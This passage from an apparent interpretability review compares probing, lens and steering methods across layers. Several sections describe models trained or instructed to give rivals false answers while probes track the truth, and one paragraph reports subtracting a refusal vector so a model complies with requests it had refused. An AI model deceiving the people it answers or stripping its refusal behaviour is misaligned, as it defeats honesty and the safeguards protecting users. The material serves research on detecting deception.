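Tuomi gives two more rules for building pairs. The prompts should share an opening of several words before they diverge and have the same token at the position where the researcher reads the activations. The table shows what happened at layer 20 when the first words of the two prompts were capitalised differently. The last column compares each difference vector with the one from prompts that share an opening.

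| First prompt | Second prompt | Highest-ranked food word | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| The hot dog was | The cold dog was | 4th | 0.85 |
| The hot dog was | the cold dog was | 13th | 0.64 |
| My grandmother said that the hot dog was | My grandmother said that the cold dog was | 1st | 1.00 |

Changing "The" to "the" alone produced a difference of length 40, compared with 68 between the hot dog and the cold dog. Adding a vector of length 40 at right angles to one of length 68 turns it by about 30 degrees. The effect is so large partly because first tokens have very large activations. By layer 24 all three versions showed food words clearly, so the mismatch mainly distorts the middle of a profile. Averaging over many pairs reduces the problem if capitalisation varies at random between the classes, but not if one class consistently starts in lower case.

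To test the rule about the current token, Tuomi used sentences about reading a novel or watching a lecture that ended in "boring" or "dull". When both sentences ended in the same word, the difference showed "novels" and "literary" on one side and "seminar" and "attendees" on the other from layer 4. When one ended in "dull" and the other in "boring", the difference at layer 1 had a length of about 30 instead of 3 to 5, and word endings such as "ers" and "ly" dominated the difference until layer 30. These endings look like ways to continue the two words, as in "duller" and "boringly", so a mismatch in the current token probably also creates a mismatch in the next token.

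The length of the mismatched difference rose from 34.5 at layer 4 to 76.2 at layer 30, then fell to 26.9 at layer 32. In a raw profile, the rise would look like a concept that strengthens with depth. The final normalisation may explain the drop, if it had already been applied to the recorded last state.

The film-review template breaks a rule at both positions discussed so far, because the adjectives are different tokens and the final "is" leads to different predictions. At "This" in "This movie is", the current token is the same in both classes and the model probably predicts "movie" in both, so a profile measured there would be harder to attribute to the next word.

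The evidence for these rules is fairly narrow. Tuomi selected the examples from several hundred readings. The effect of breaking the rule about predictions is visible in the word lists, but its size was not measured. The words also depend on the network. In five networks that differed only in their random initial weights, the top ten words for the same distinction had an average overlap of just 0.08, although all five drew the distinction.

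### Giving the concept and the answer different labels

Some concepts are hard to measure at tokens away from the answer. For example, a model judging whether a statement is true may form its judgement at the token just before it replies. The alternative to measuring elsewhere is to find or create cases in which the concept and the reply don't match.

In an early example, *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained models to answer correctly when the prompt mentioned "Alice" and to make a systematic mistake when it mentioned "Bob". In one task, Bob's sums were wrong in the first digit, so 40 + 20 = 70 counted as correct for Bob. A probe trained only on Alice's prompts could be detecting either the truth or the answer the model is about to give, since the two always agree. They differ on Bob's prompts, so testing the probe there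 can show which one it detects.

In the middle layers, the probes usually kept tracking the truth even when the model's answer was wrong. An early version of the study, with only the addition task, found that most kinds of probe often switched to the model's answer in later layers. The later version, with 12 datasets, describes the late layers as less predictable. The truth could still be decoded at the final layer, where a probe trained on the correct labels for Bob's prompts reached an AUROC of about 0.862, compared with 0.867 for Alice's. The change was in which signal a probe picked up when its training data did not distinguish the truth from the model's answer.

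*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) makes the same point with a cleaner design. The prompt states a secret value, 0 or 1, and the model should report it truthfully to an ally but give a rival the opposite value. On ally trials, the true value and the required answer are the same, so a probe trained there on "truth" is identical to one trained on "answer". On rival trials they are opposites, so the probe's AUROC for the true value and its AUROC for the required answer must add up to 1. The table gives the final-layer AUROC for the true value on rival trials, both for models that learned the game through rewards and for models that only followed an instruction.

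| Model | False answers to rivals | Probe trained on allies only | Probe trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, rewarded | 100% | 0.006 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, rewarded | 100% | 0.056 | 1.000 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, instructed | 94% | 0.019 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, rewarded, one fixed answer to rivals | 47% | 0.815 | 1.000 |
| Mistral-7B, rewarded, one fixed answer to rivals | 54% | 0.969 | 1.000 |

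The ally-only probes in the first three rows ranked the trials almost perfectly backwards. They had reached 1.000 in earlier layers, so their scores on rival trials peak and then collapse, as if the model had discarded the truth. The probe trained on both roles reached 1.000 by layer 4 in Gemma and stayed there. It had about twice as many training examples, which may explain part of its advantage, but it could not have read the value at the final layer if the model had erased it.

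The last two rows come from models that gave rivals the same answer whatever the true value was. There was no reversed answer for the ally-only probes to follow, so they mostly tracked the truth. A researcher can't tell from good validation scores whether a probe tracks the truth or the model's answer. In one test with an instructed Llama model, two probes each scored 100% on held-out ally trials, but 0.080 and 0.986 on the same rival trials.

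The main limitation is that the prompt states the value, so the probe may only be finding a copy of it. Jayabahu also tested a version where the model had to work out the value by comparing two quantities. In an instructed Gemma model, the probe trained on both roles stayed at chance through layer 16 and reached 1.000 by layer 24. This is better evidence that the middle layers computed something. The required answer cannot explain the result, because on rival trials that answer is the opposite of the truth.

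Using deceptive instructions doesn't automatically separate a statement's truth from the model's answer. In *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, Long, Fu and colleagues (2025) told models to judge statements truthfully, neutrally or deceptively. They trained a separate probe for each instruction to predict the answer the model was supposed to give. Under all three instructions, accuracy peaked near layer 14 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and near layer 21 of 42 in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. They conclude that the model's factual signal persists under deception and that later layers change the word it produces.

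That may be right, but the accuracy curves can't show it. Under the deceptive instruction, the answer would be the truth with "True" and "False" swapped. Swapping every label reverses a probe's direction but doesn't change its accuracy, so the curves would look alike whether a layer encoded the truth or the answer. Training the probe on truthful prompts and testing it on deceptive ones would distinguish the two cases.

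For the concept of truth, there is some indirect evidence of this separation. Under the deceptive instruction, Gemma's answers to negated statements still matched the facts 44% of the time. If the probes accurately predicted the answers the instruction called for on these statements, they were probably not just detecting the next word.

Long and colleagues also compared average activations under the truthful and deceptive instructions, after splitting them into features with sparse autoencoders. In Llama, the gap was widest around layers 10 to 16. This contrast avoids most of the next-token problem because, if half the statements are true, an obedient model says "True" half the time under either instruction, so the effect of the answer words largely cancels out when the averages are compared. The instructions still differ, since one contains "honest" and the other "dishonest".

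### Translating the difference into words

A researcher can apply the logit lens to a mean-difference vector from a late layer to see which tokens it favours. If "True" and "False", or "great" and "terrible", appear at the top, the vector contains the answer. Their absence is much weaker evidence that it doesn't, especially in the middle layers, where the logit lens rarely recovers even the model's own prediction.

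It can also miss concepts. Linear probes distinguished "dog" in "hot dog" from "dog" in "cold dog" almost perfectly in the three models Tuomi compared. Yet in Qwen2.5-1.5B, the highest-ranked food word in the difference at that position was 60th. Averaging the differences between "hot dog" and five other kinds of dog improved the best rank to 20th, which is still too low to appear in a top-ten list.

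The tuned lens is more sensitive in the middle layers. When it is applied to a difference between two activations, its constant term cancels, leaving only the linear map. However, the map is trained to use anything that predicts the output, including features that merely co-occur with certain words. If favourable reviews in the training text often lead to "great", the map can turn a mid-layer sentiment signal into "great" even where the model isn't about to output that word. The tuned lens may therefore make a vector that represents the concept look as if it represents the next output.

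The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, appeared in 2026 and uses the model's own later layers instead of a map trained to predict. Dimofte, Bau and colleagues (2026), in *Model Internals Speak Volumes*, describe how it works. One measures how a small change in the activation at layer $l$ changes the final layer, and averages this effect over many texts and positions to get a matrix $\bar J_l$. Applied to a mean difference, the lens gives

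$$W_U\,\bar J_l\,\Delta_l,$$

where $W_U$ is the unembedding. Apart from the final normalisation, this is the average change in each token's score from adding a small amount of $\Delta_l$ at layer $l$. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) reads directions in this way and lists the tokens with the highest and lowest scores.

The J-lens also counts effects on later positions, so it can reveal words the model may use several tokens from now. But it doesn't separate a concept from output in general. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) describes the lens's reading as an expectation over the outputs the model anticipates. If "Tokyo" ranks high for a mean-difference vector from a middle layer, the model may be about to output it, or may be disposed to output it later.

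The J-lens is also a poor substitute for a probe. Dimofte and colleagues studied two models that had to navigate a grid, and measured how much probability the J-lens gave to words about direction. This probability was high across the middle layers and fell sharply in the last ones. At the layer where it peaked in GPT-OSS-20B, a linear probe predicted the model's next move with 80% accuracy at the positions where the signal was strongest. Choosing the move whose word the J-lens ranked highest gave 27% accuracy, compared with 25% by chance. A concept's words can therefore be prominent in the J-lens at layers where their ranking is still a poor guide to which of the concept's values applies.

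### Removing or scrambling the answer words

Another control, similar to one that Guda used, removes each activation's component along the difference between the answer tokens' unembedding vectors. In a version of Jayabahu's game where the model answered with the digit itself, removing this component and retraining the ally-only probe barely changed the probe's AUROC on rival trials, which stayed at 0.000 in Gemma and went from 0.998 to 0.997 in Llama.

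The probe may still have depended on the answer, even though the result didn't change. In Gemma it still ranked the true values backwards, as it would if it followed the required answer. A model can represent a coming answer along many directions, and before the last layers most of these don't match the unembedding. Even in the last layers, the directions for other words can represent the same preference. If the direction from "terrible" to "great" has a cosine of 0.6 with the direction from "bad" to "good", removing the first leaves 80% of the second's length. Removing the directions for more words removes more of the answer, but for a concept such as sentiment it also removes more of the concept.

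Swapping the answer labels avoids the need to choose directions. For the film reviews, half of the prompts could ask for "A" if the review is positive and "B" if it is negative, and the other half could reverse this assignment. Each class then leads to both letters equally often, so the letters cancel out of the mean difference. The swap must be balanced within each class, and the model has to follow the assignment reliably.

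Jayabahu went further and drew a new pair of letters and a new code for every trial. The absolute correlation between the required answer and which of the two letters encoded it never exceeded 0.05. All the results in the table above come from this version. The ally-only probes still ranked the true values backwards, so they tracked the meaning of the answer and not the letter. Swapping labels controls for the word the model produces, but a model about to output "K" may still represent the "1" that K stands for. Only the rival trials separated the truth from the required answer, because the two disagree there.

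The random codes also made the game harder to learn. With the original rewards, only one of the four model families Jayabahu trained on this version learned to tell allies the truth and rivals the opposite.

### Leaving out the last layers

In a study of how models refuse requests, Arditi and colleagues (2024) discarded the last fifth of layers when choosing a mean-difference vector. That cutoff is close to the 21% that Lombardo and colleagues found for the final phase. But a fixed fraction doesn't suit every model, because the final phase in the Qwen2.5 models had about the same number of layers regardless of depth. A six-layer final phase would take up 21% of a 28-layer model but 9% of a 64-layer one, where discarding the last fifth would remove seven usable layers.

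Researchers who use the J-lens choose other limits. *U-Space* (2026) reports that the lens gives its clearest readings from about a third of the way through the network until the last few layers, where the next token dominates. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) uses layers from 38% to 92% of the network's depth, a range its authors took from earlier work without looking at their own labels. That range includes more than half of the layers that the last-fifth rule would discard.

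Leaving out the last fifth of the layers also doesn't remove artifacts that begin earlier. In one of Jayabahu's Llama models, the ally-only probe had an AUROC of 0.000 for the true value at layers 18 to 21 of 32, well before the cutoff at about layer 26.

Mallen and colleagues suggest a rule that depends on the curve instead. It takes the earliest layer at which

$$\mathrm{AUROC}(l) - 0.5 \ge 0.95\,(\mathrm{AUROC}_{\max} - 0.5).$$

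If the best layer reaches 0.98, the rule picks the first layer that reaches 0.956. On a nearly flat curve, the rule favours the layers furthest from the output. This suits a probe that should keep tracking the truth when the model answers falsely, but the rule may pick a layer where the probe only detects the words of the prompt, as Leung's probe on the embeddings did.

### Concepts that belong near the output

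These controls can also remove the difference the researcher wants to find. Some concepts are about the output, such as the language of a reply, its tone, or whether the model is about to give a false answer. For these concepts, researchers should expect the difference to grow up to the last layer, and matching the next words would erase it. A late layer is a reasonable choice for a monitor that has to catch a false answer before the user sees it, because detection depends on information about the answer.

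Even in the film reviews, the model can assign a higher probability to "great" only if it has extracted some information about the review. A late peak is therefore evidence that the model turned sentiment into a word, but it is a poor guide to where the model first computed the sentiment.

Other concepts may become readable late because the model needs many layers to compute them. In Jayabahu's game, the value the model had to work out became readable at least 12 layers later than the value stated in the prompt. A harder inference could take even more layers, and a researcher who excluded the late layers might wrongly conclude that the model never made that inference.

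The peak need not come late when the contrast leaves out the answer. *Computation Over Geometry* (Deng, 2026) tested whether models represent that two sentences mean the same thing. The sentences in each pair share almost all their words, like "the dog chased the cat" and "the cat chased the dog", and matching pairs have no more words in common than non-matching ones. The model reads both sentences with the labels "A" and "B" but without a question, so it isn't about to say whether they match. A linear probe then reads the last token.

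In Llama-3-8B, the probe's AUROC peaked at 0.897 at layer 16 of 32 and fell to 0.731 after the final normalisation. Replacing the second sentence with an unrelated one lowered the layer-16 score to 0.542, so the probe depended on how the two sentences were related. In Qwen2.5-14B, the AUROC peaked at 0.950 at layer 36 of 48 and was still 0.940 at the end, a drop well within the measurement uncertainty.

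Deng thinks the difference arises because Llama's last layers largely overwrite the comparison in the stream to predict the next token, while Qwen's keep it. This fits the growth in late updates that Lombardo and colleagues measured, although they did not study Llama. However, Deng inferred this from two curves, and Llama's 0.731 is well above chance, so some of the information remains there.

The two models also differ in how well they answer when asked directly whether two sentences mean the same thing. Qwen2.5-14B's answers had an AUROC of 0.960, and Llama's only 0.614. Qwen may retain the comparison through the last layer because, after two labelled sentences, it predicts text comparing them. If so, its high score there partly reflects what it might output next, even though the prompt asks no question. Comparing the next-token probabilities after matching and non-matching pairs would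 test this.

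## Intervention experiments at and away from the peak

A well-designed contrast can show what a layer's activations distinguish, but not whether later layers respond to the distinction. Researchers test this by changing the activations during a run and measuring the effect on the output. If the peak layer is where a concept affects behaviour, changing the concept there should affect the output more than changing it elsewhere. Henry's small pilot found no greater effect at separation peaks, and larger experiments on other readouts give mixed results.

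### Adding, removing and swapping

Steering tests whether adding a vector is enough to shift the output, and ablation tests whether the model needs the direction it removes. Activation patching swaps a whole activation, so it tests whether anything in that activation matters, and the researcher doesn't have to choose a direction first.

For small changes, one quantity governs all three. Let $y$ be an output score, such as the score for "great" minus the score for "terrible", and let $g_l$ be its gradient at layer $l$, which gives the change in $y$ per unit change in each coordinate. The effects on $y$ are then approximately

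$$\text{steering: } \alpha\, g_l\!\cdot v, \qquad \text{ablation: } -(h_l\!\cdot u)(g_l\!\cdot u), \qquad \text{patching: } g_l\!\cdot(h'_l - h_l),$$

where $v$ is the added vector, $\alpha$ its multiplier, $u$ the removed direction at length 1, and $h'_l$ the activation from the other run. The raw difference norm and probe accuracy don't depend on $g_l$ at all. If the mean difference is (3, 0) at one layer and (1, 1) at another, and the gradient is (0, 1) at both, the longer difference has no effect on the output and the shorter one does. Real interventions are usually too large for this approximation to be accurate, but it shows why the two kinds of profile can peak at different layers.

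Patching can locate a concept only if it covers just part of a layer. Patching every token position in any layer makes the model reproduce the other run's output exactly, because the later layers depend on nothing else. Marks and Tegmark therefore patched only small groups of positions and layers, and used the results to guide where they computed their truth vectors. However, a patch from a statement about Toronto into one about Chicago carries over everything that differs between the two, so it identifies a promising place to look for a truth direction but not the direction itself.

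Mo, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *What's in a Name?*, patched activations for invented drug names. Language models tend to treat "dimicillin" as an antibiotic because of its ending, while "dimiglimto" has no medical ending. The researchers ran OLMo-3-7B-Instruct on names without a medical ending, replaced one activation at a time with its counterpart from a name with one, and measured the change in the answer's probability. Across 168 cases, the effect was strong at the last token of the drug name in about layers 2 to 10, and at the final token of the prompt in later layers. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gave a similar pattern. The model seems to compute the drug class at the name and then move it to the final token, where it answers. A profile measured only at the final token would not show the earlier stage.

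Mo and colleagues also used distributed alignment search, which learns directions by optimising their effect on the output. The learned directions could push the model's behaviour either way from the early-middle layers. A mean-difference vector is computed from the texts alone, so it may fail at a layer where a learned direction succeeds, and its failure doesn't prove that the layer has no influence. A learned direction is fitted to the same outcome it is tested on, so its success shows that the layer can control the answer but is weaker evidence that the model normally uses that direction.

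### Where the peaks agree and disagree

Three studies measured both readability and effects across layers. *A Probe Shift Is Not a Fairness Fix* (Bourrel, Issam and Spanakis, 2026) steered speech recognisers. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) ablated directions in models trained on text and images. *Causal Interventions on Continuous Variables* (Zhou, McCoy and Frank, 2026) edited vectors that influence a model's choice of grammatical structure.

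| Model and label | Layers where it is most readable | Layers where the intervention works |
|---|---|---|
| Whisper, speaker's sex or gender | Peak at 9 of 24 | Peak at 23 |
| HuBERT, speaker's age group | Peak at 13 of 24 | Peak at 12 |
| Chameleon-7B, navigation or logic task | All 32 equally | Peak at 5 |
| Llama-2-13B, structure of earlier sentences | From 5 of 40 | From 15 |
| Llama-2-13B, verb's preferred structure | From about 10 of 40 | From 5 |

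Bourrel and colleagues looked for directions that separate groups of speakers, such as teenagers and people in their forties. They then pushed the activations of the group with more transcription errors towards those of the other group. Across layers, the rank correlation between probe accuracy and the reduction in errors was 0.64 for age in HuBERT and 0.004 for sex or gender in Whisper.

The Whisper result is weaker evidence of a mismatch than it looks. Its error rates for men and women differed by only 0.76 percentage points, and the clearest improvements from steering were 0.22 to 0.24 points. If the true effect is close to zero at every layer, the layer with the largest measured benefit mostly reflects noise, and no readout could predict it. HuBERT had more room to improve, with a 9.9-point gap between the two age groups, but steering reduced errors by only 0.44 points in the follow-up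 test.

In Chameleon-7B, Zhang and colleagues computed the difference between the average embeddings of text tokens and image tokens, and removed that direction while the model did text-only tasks. Removing it at layer 5 lowered accuracy on navigation instructions by 27.6 percentage points and raised accuracy on logical expressions by 5.6 points. The navigation loss was about 21 points at layers 6 and 7 and at most 6 points at layers 0 to 4, and a separate run found no loss at layer 20. A probe distinguished the two tasks with 100% accuracy at all 32 layers, because the navigation instructions use words like "left" and "forward" and the logical expressions use "True" and "and".

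The probe's accuracy curve was flat and did not single out layer 5, but the probe detected the task, whereas the ablation removed a difference between text and images. A closer comparison uses a probe that receives only the activation's projection onto the removed direction. This probe was also 100% accurate at layer 5, but it averaged 94% over layers 0 to 6 and 98% over layers 7 to 15, so it could narrow the choice of layers but not single out layer 5. In Qwen3-VL-8B, ablation had its main effect at layer 8, where projections onto the removed direction distinguished the tasks 54% of the time, compared with an average of 82.5% for random directions.

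Navigation accuracy fell from 42.0% to 14.4%, although guessing on these yes-or-no questions would score about half. Losing spatial reasoning alone should not push accuracy that low. The model may have stopped giving well-formed answers or started reversing them. Accuracy on the logic questions, which also have two possible answers, did not fall, so any such disruption must have been specific to the navigation prompts. Reporting the share of valid answers would show how much of the loss came from spatial reasoning.

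Zhou and colleagues studied verbs like "give", which allow both "gave her a book" and "gave a book to her". A model becomes more likely to use one of these structures after reading several sentences that use it. The researchers averaged the activations at the verb after such sentences, then added the resulting vector at the verb of a new sentence. Probes could detect the structure of the earlier sentences from layer 5 onwards, but adding the vectors reliably moved the model towards that structure only from layer 15 onwards. They tested steering at layers 10 and 15 but none in between, so it could have become reliable at any layer from 11 to 15.

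Part of this delay may come from how the vectors were built. Each vector is an average activation, not a difference between two averages, so the vectors for both structures contain a shared offset. At layer 10, both vectors often pushed the model in the same direction, as they would if the offset dominated. Subtracting one average from the other would cancel the offset and might reveal an effect at earlier layers.

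The verb's own preference showed the opposite order. Editing it in the vector at layer 5 already changed the model's choice of structure, but a regression could not predict the preferences of unseen verbs well until about layer 10. Early layers may mainly encode which verb it is, and later layers may compute its preference from that. Making one verb's early activation more like another's would then change the preference computed later, so an intervention on a concept can work before the concept is readable.

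### Predicting steering from the logit lens

Since probe accuracy is an unreliable guide, Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, proposes a different readout, the Linear Accessibility Profile. Its main measure is the accuracy of the logit lens. For $N$ prompts with correct next tokens $t_i$, it is

$$A_{\text{lin}}(l) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\!\left[\arg\max_{v}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}(h_l^{(i)})\big)_v = t_i\right],$$

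the share of prompts for which the unembedding already ranks the correct token first at layer $l$. It needs no training. The profile adds two secondary measures. One is the gain in accuracy from putting a small trained neural network before the unembedding, and the other is how strongly small random changes at that layer affect the output.

To test the measure, Billa computed mean-difference vectors between prompts whose answer is a chosen target token and prompts with other answers. Adding the vector to the other prompts should make the target more likely. The main comparison used families of similarly templated prompts with two possible answers, such as "Europe" and "Asia" or "metal" and "wood", and about 88 prompts per answer. Across the 23 or 24 families in each of five models, the highest logit-lens accuracy at any layer had a rank correlation of 0.86 to 0.91 with the largest steering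 effect.

Part of the correlation comes from families where logit lens accuracy was very low at every layer and steering had little effect. Among families with a peak accuracy above 10%, the correlation ranged from 0.50 to 0.93 across models and was 0.52 in Gemma-2-2B. When Billa compared families with different formats and numbers of answers, the correlation was 0.18. A researcher choosing between concepts as varied as sentiment and refusal is probably making a comparison more like this last one.

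The evidence on choosing a layer comes mainly from five families in Gemma-2-2B. Over all combinations of family and layer, logit-lens accuracy and steering effect had a rank correlation of 0.78. Both increase with depth, and the partial correlation controlling for layer number was 0.51. This may still be too high, because the control removes only a linear trend, while logit-lens accuracy is zero for the first 16 layers and then climbs steeply. Two curves that stay at zero until layer 18 and then jump would have a partial correlation of exactly 1, even if they jumped for unrelated reasons.

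A stricter test is whether choosing layers with the logit lens works better than using a fixed rule. The table shows the increase in the target's probability for the three families with at least ten target prompts. The logit-lens column excludes the last layer, where the lens gives erratic results.

| Family | Best layer | Layer chosen by logit lens | Second-to-last layer | Layer chosen by trained probe |
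|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequences ("Monday, Tuesday, Wednesday,") | 0.350 | 0.350 | 0.350 | 0.004 |
| Arithmetic | 0.130 | 0.130 | 0.120 | 0.113 |
| Geography | 0.084 | 0.084 | 0.066 | 0.034 |

The logit lens found the best layer each time, but steering at the second-to-last layer every time achieved 100%, 92% and 79% of the best result. Most of the benefit over the usual choice of a middle layer therefore comes from steering at a late layer.

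The trained probes were at least 93% accurate at every layer in cross-validation, yet steering in the early layers had no effect. Billa attributes the high accuracy to the 2,304 coordinates, which give a probe enough freedom to separate any two groups. That would explain high accuracy on the training prompts, but not on the held-out ones. The words in the prompts may have been enough to identify the class even in the earliest layers. Uneven classes may also have contributed. The target in the sequence family, "November", was the answer to only 10 of 433 prompts, so always guessing "other" would be 97.7% accurate. If the probes separated the same groups as the steering vectors, the layer where the probes were most accurate may have been close to arbitrary.

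Billa divides layers into those where a concept is absent, those where it is present but nonlinearly encoded, and those where the unembedding can read it. On this account, mean-difference steering works only in the last group. "Nonlinearly encoded" seems too strong, because the tuned lens, a linear method, raised accuracy for geography at layer 22 from 26% to 70%. So at least some of the information the logit lens misses is linearly readable, but in a format the unembedding can't use.

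### Counting the output twice

Proximity to the output affects both the predictor and the outcome in this comparison, because both depend on the same token. At layers where the logit lens decodes "Paris", the mean difference usually has a component along that word's unembedding vector, so adding the mean difference near the last layer raises the score for "Paris" almost directly.

Billa presents this link as the reason the method works, and it convincingly explains single-token steering. But the link also means that the correlation is only weak evidence of where a model uses a concept. The steered completions fit this reading. After an intervention at layer 22, Gemma-2-2B completed "The capital of England is" with "Paris, the capital of France is Paris". The vector seems to have forced the word "Paris", and the model then continued with a true statement about France.

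The model's ordinary accuracy and the size of the intervention could each explain some of the correlation across concepts. Logit-lens accuracy was 47 to 95% on prompts that the model answered correctly and 0 to 17% on prompts it got wrong, so ordinary accuracy might predict steering nearly as well as logit-lens accuracy does. The interventions also differ in size, with vector lengths from 2.4 to 149 in the ten families for which Billa lists them. Among those ten, the steering effect has a rank correlation of about 0.68 with vector length and 0.55 with logit-lens accuracy. Ten families are too few to say which predictor is better, but some concepts may steer well simply because their vectors are longer.

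Behaviour that extends over many words would be a better test. In a small experiment on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, subtracting a refusal vector at layer 13 of 16 made the model comply with requests it had refused, while subtracting it at layer 0 had no effect. The increase in compliance correlated at 0.945 with how well the vector separated harmful from harmless prompts at the same layer. Ordinary readability therefore predicted steering in this case, but the experiment steered at only eight layers, and both quantities rose with depth.

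### Different features at the same layer

Even at a well-chosen layer, a probe may read information that the model doesn't use. Tiwari and colleagues examined a truth probe at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, next to the layer where Long and colleagues found truth most readable. The prompts told the model to answer "True" or "False" deceptively. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder to split each activation into features, each with a direction $d_i$ and a strength $f_i$. They ranked the features by how closely $d_i$ aligned with the probe, and separately by how sensitive the model's preference for "True" over "False" was to $f_i$. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings.

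They then subtracted selected features from the activations. Removing features that ranked highly on both lists changed 13% of answers with 16 features and 27% with 54. Removing features that ranked highly only for the probe changed 6%, and removing random features changed 1%. The model gave a valid answer every time. The gap was smaller on statements not used in the rankings, where removing shared features changed 12.2% of answers and removing probe-only features changed 8.5%.

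The table gives averages over five runs, with 16 features removed each time.

| Features removed | Answers changed | Relative shift in probe score |
|---|---|---|
| Largest contribution to the probe's score, including feature strength | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| High on both rankings | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| Most aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| Highest model sensitivity | 5.4% | 0.06 |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.002 |

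Removing the features most aligned with the probe changed the probe's score three times as much as removing the shared features did, but changed half as many answers. The size of the intervention doesn't explain the smaller effect on answers, since removing the aligned features took away more of the activation's length (13.9% versus 5.7%). Alignment is a poor way to find the features that affect answers, partly because it ignores activation strength. The most effective set was also selected using the probe, but that selection took strength into account.

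The probe's direction separated true from false statements with an AUROC of 0.98, but removing it completely changed 18% of answers. A direction can therefore separate the statements almost perfectly at the peak and have a modest effect on the answer.

It is also unclear whether the effective features represent truth or only the next word. Removing 16 shared features changed the model's answer from "True" to "False" on 86 of 800 statements, and from "False" to "True" on only 4. Much of that imbalance is because the model originally answered "True" 710 times, but 12% of its "True" answers changed, compared with 4% of its "False" answers. The researchers had selected these features partly for their effect on the two words, at the token just before the answer.

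### Doses and random directions

Comparing interventions across layers requires added vectors of comparable size relative to the activations. Bourrel and colleagues scaled every direction to length 1 and multiplied it by a fixed strength. When activation norms grow with depth, this makes the intervention relatively weaker in later layers. Billa added the full mean difference, which tends to make the intervention stronger in later layers because the vector usually gets longer. Setting the added vector's length as a share of the average activation length at the same layer and position makes the comparison fairer.

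Testing only one dose can still mislead. In Liquid, another model that Zhang and colleagues tested, removing 50% of a direction's component lowered performance on the spatial task by 5.6 points more than on the control task. Removing 55% increased that gap to 40.0 points, and removing all of it ruined performance on both tasks. Testing several doses at each layer would reveal such sudden changes. For some of their other models, Zhang and colleagues also chose the dose on 125 examples and found that the effect persisted on 125 others.

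Intervening on random directions tests whether any disturbance of the same size would have the same effect. For ablation, the control also needs to match how much of the activation is removed. A random direction in 4,096 dimensions typically holds about 1/64 of an activation's length, so removing it hardly changes anything. Zhang and colleagues therefore also rescaled 20 random removals in Chameleon-7B to take away as much as the real one. Removing the real direction hurt navigation by 15.2 points more than logic, while the average difference for the random removals was −1.9 points.

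Random controls can also weaken a finding. In another Chameleon-7B experiment, ablating the direction at layer 5 lowered the navigation score by 13.2 points, and adding it back at layer 6 recovered 8.0 of them. Adding random directions of the same size recovered 6.8 points on average, so the recovery was not specific to the direction.

Bourrel and colleagues recommend further comparisons, including mean differences computed from shuffled labels or from two halves of one class. Unlike uniformly random directions, these controls follow the uneven variance of real activations. Their study lacked such comparisons, so almost any perturbation might have produced its small improvements.

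### Effects that fade and layers that compensate

An intervention's effect can be strong at one layer and disappear before the output. In Wav2Vec2, Bourrel and colleagues steered recordings of male speakers along a probe's direction at layer 4. At the next layer, the share that a probe classified as female rose from 8% to 99.87%. By the last layer, the share was 40.6%, compared with 39.7% without steering. Transcription errors rose slightly.

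The jump at the next layer is nearly guaranteed because the researchers pushed along a probe's direction and the skip connection carried the push forward. Probes at every later layer better show how long the effect lasts, but even a lasting effect may barely improve the model's performance. In one Whisper test, steering raised the share classified as female at the last encoder layer from 5% to 97%, while the error rate fell by only 0.24 points.

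Later layers may also counteract a change, which interpretability researchers call self-repair. In *Stories in Space*, Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026) steered how Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct rated the emotions in short stories. Adding a probe's weight vector at one layer was ineffective, which they attribute to later layers correcting the change. Adding probe vectors at seven layers worked. Mean-difference vectors worked at a single layer and affected other emotions less than probe vectors did, though their largest effect on the intended emotion was also smaller.

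Self-repair is only one explanation. Adding vectors at seven layers also makes the total intervention larger, so the comparison needs a stronger single-layer addition and random vectors at the same seven layers as controls. If later layers restored the original emotion after any intervention, the mean-difference vectors should have failed too. The later blocks may instead have responded little to the probe's direction.

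Ablation can make a concept the model uses look unnecessary, because later layers may rebuild what was removed (self-repair). This error is more likely at early layers, which have more layers after them to do the rebuilding. To prevent it, a researcher can remove the direction again at every later layer, or measure only the direct effect by holding the later blocks' outputs at their original values. Interventions at a peak layer also need to be compared with interventions at control layers of similar depth. When *Geometric Evolution Maps* added such controls, the apparent advantage of its handoff layers almost vanished.

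When the outcome is the next token, depth instead favors late layers, because they affect it most directly. Useful baselines are intervening at a fixed late layer, as in Billa's comparison, and adding the target word's unembedding vector, scaled to the same length as the concept vector. If the unembedding vector works just as well, the experiment hasn't shown that the concept vector does more than promote that word. The late layers' advantage is smaller when the outcome is a whole completion or an answer whose label changes from prompt to prompt.

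### Choosing layers separately

Detection and steering can need different layers, so each layer should be chosen using separate validation data and its own measure of success. Detection could be measured by accuracy on new topics, and steering by the change in behaviour at a strength that leaves unrelated answers intact. Bourrel and colleagues recommend computing directions on training data, choosing the layer and strength on validation data, and measuring the final result on a held-out test set.

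Their results show why the last step matters. They searched over models, speaker groups, layers and strengths, then reran 22 selected settings. For nine of these, the 95% confidence interval for the change in errors was entirely below zero, but the intervals do not account for the search that selected the settings. The largest improvement, 0.68 percentage points, came from only 36 recordings.
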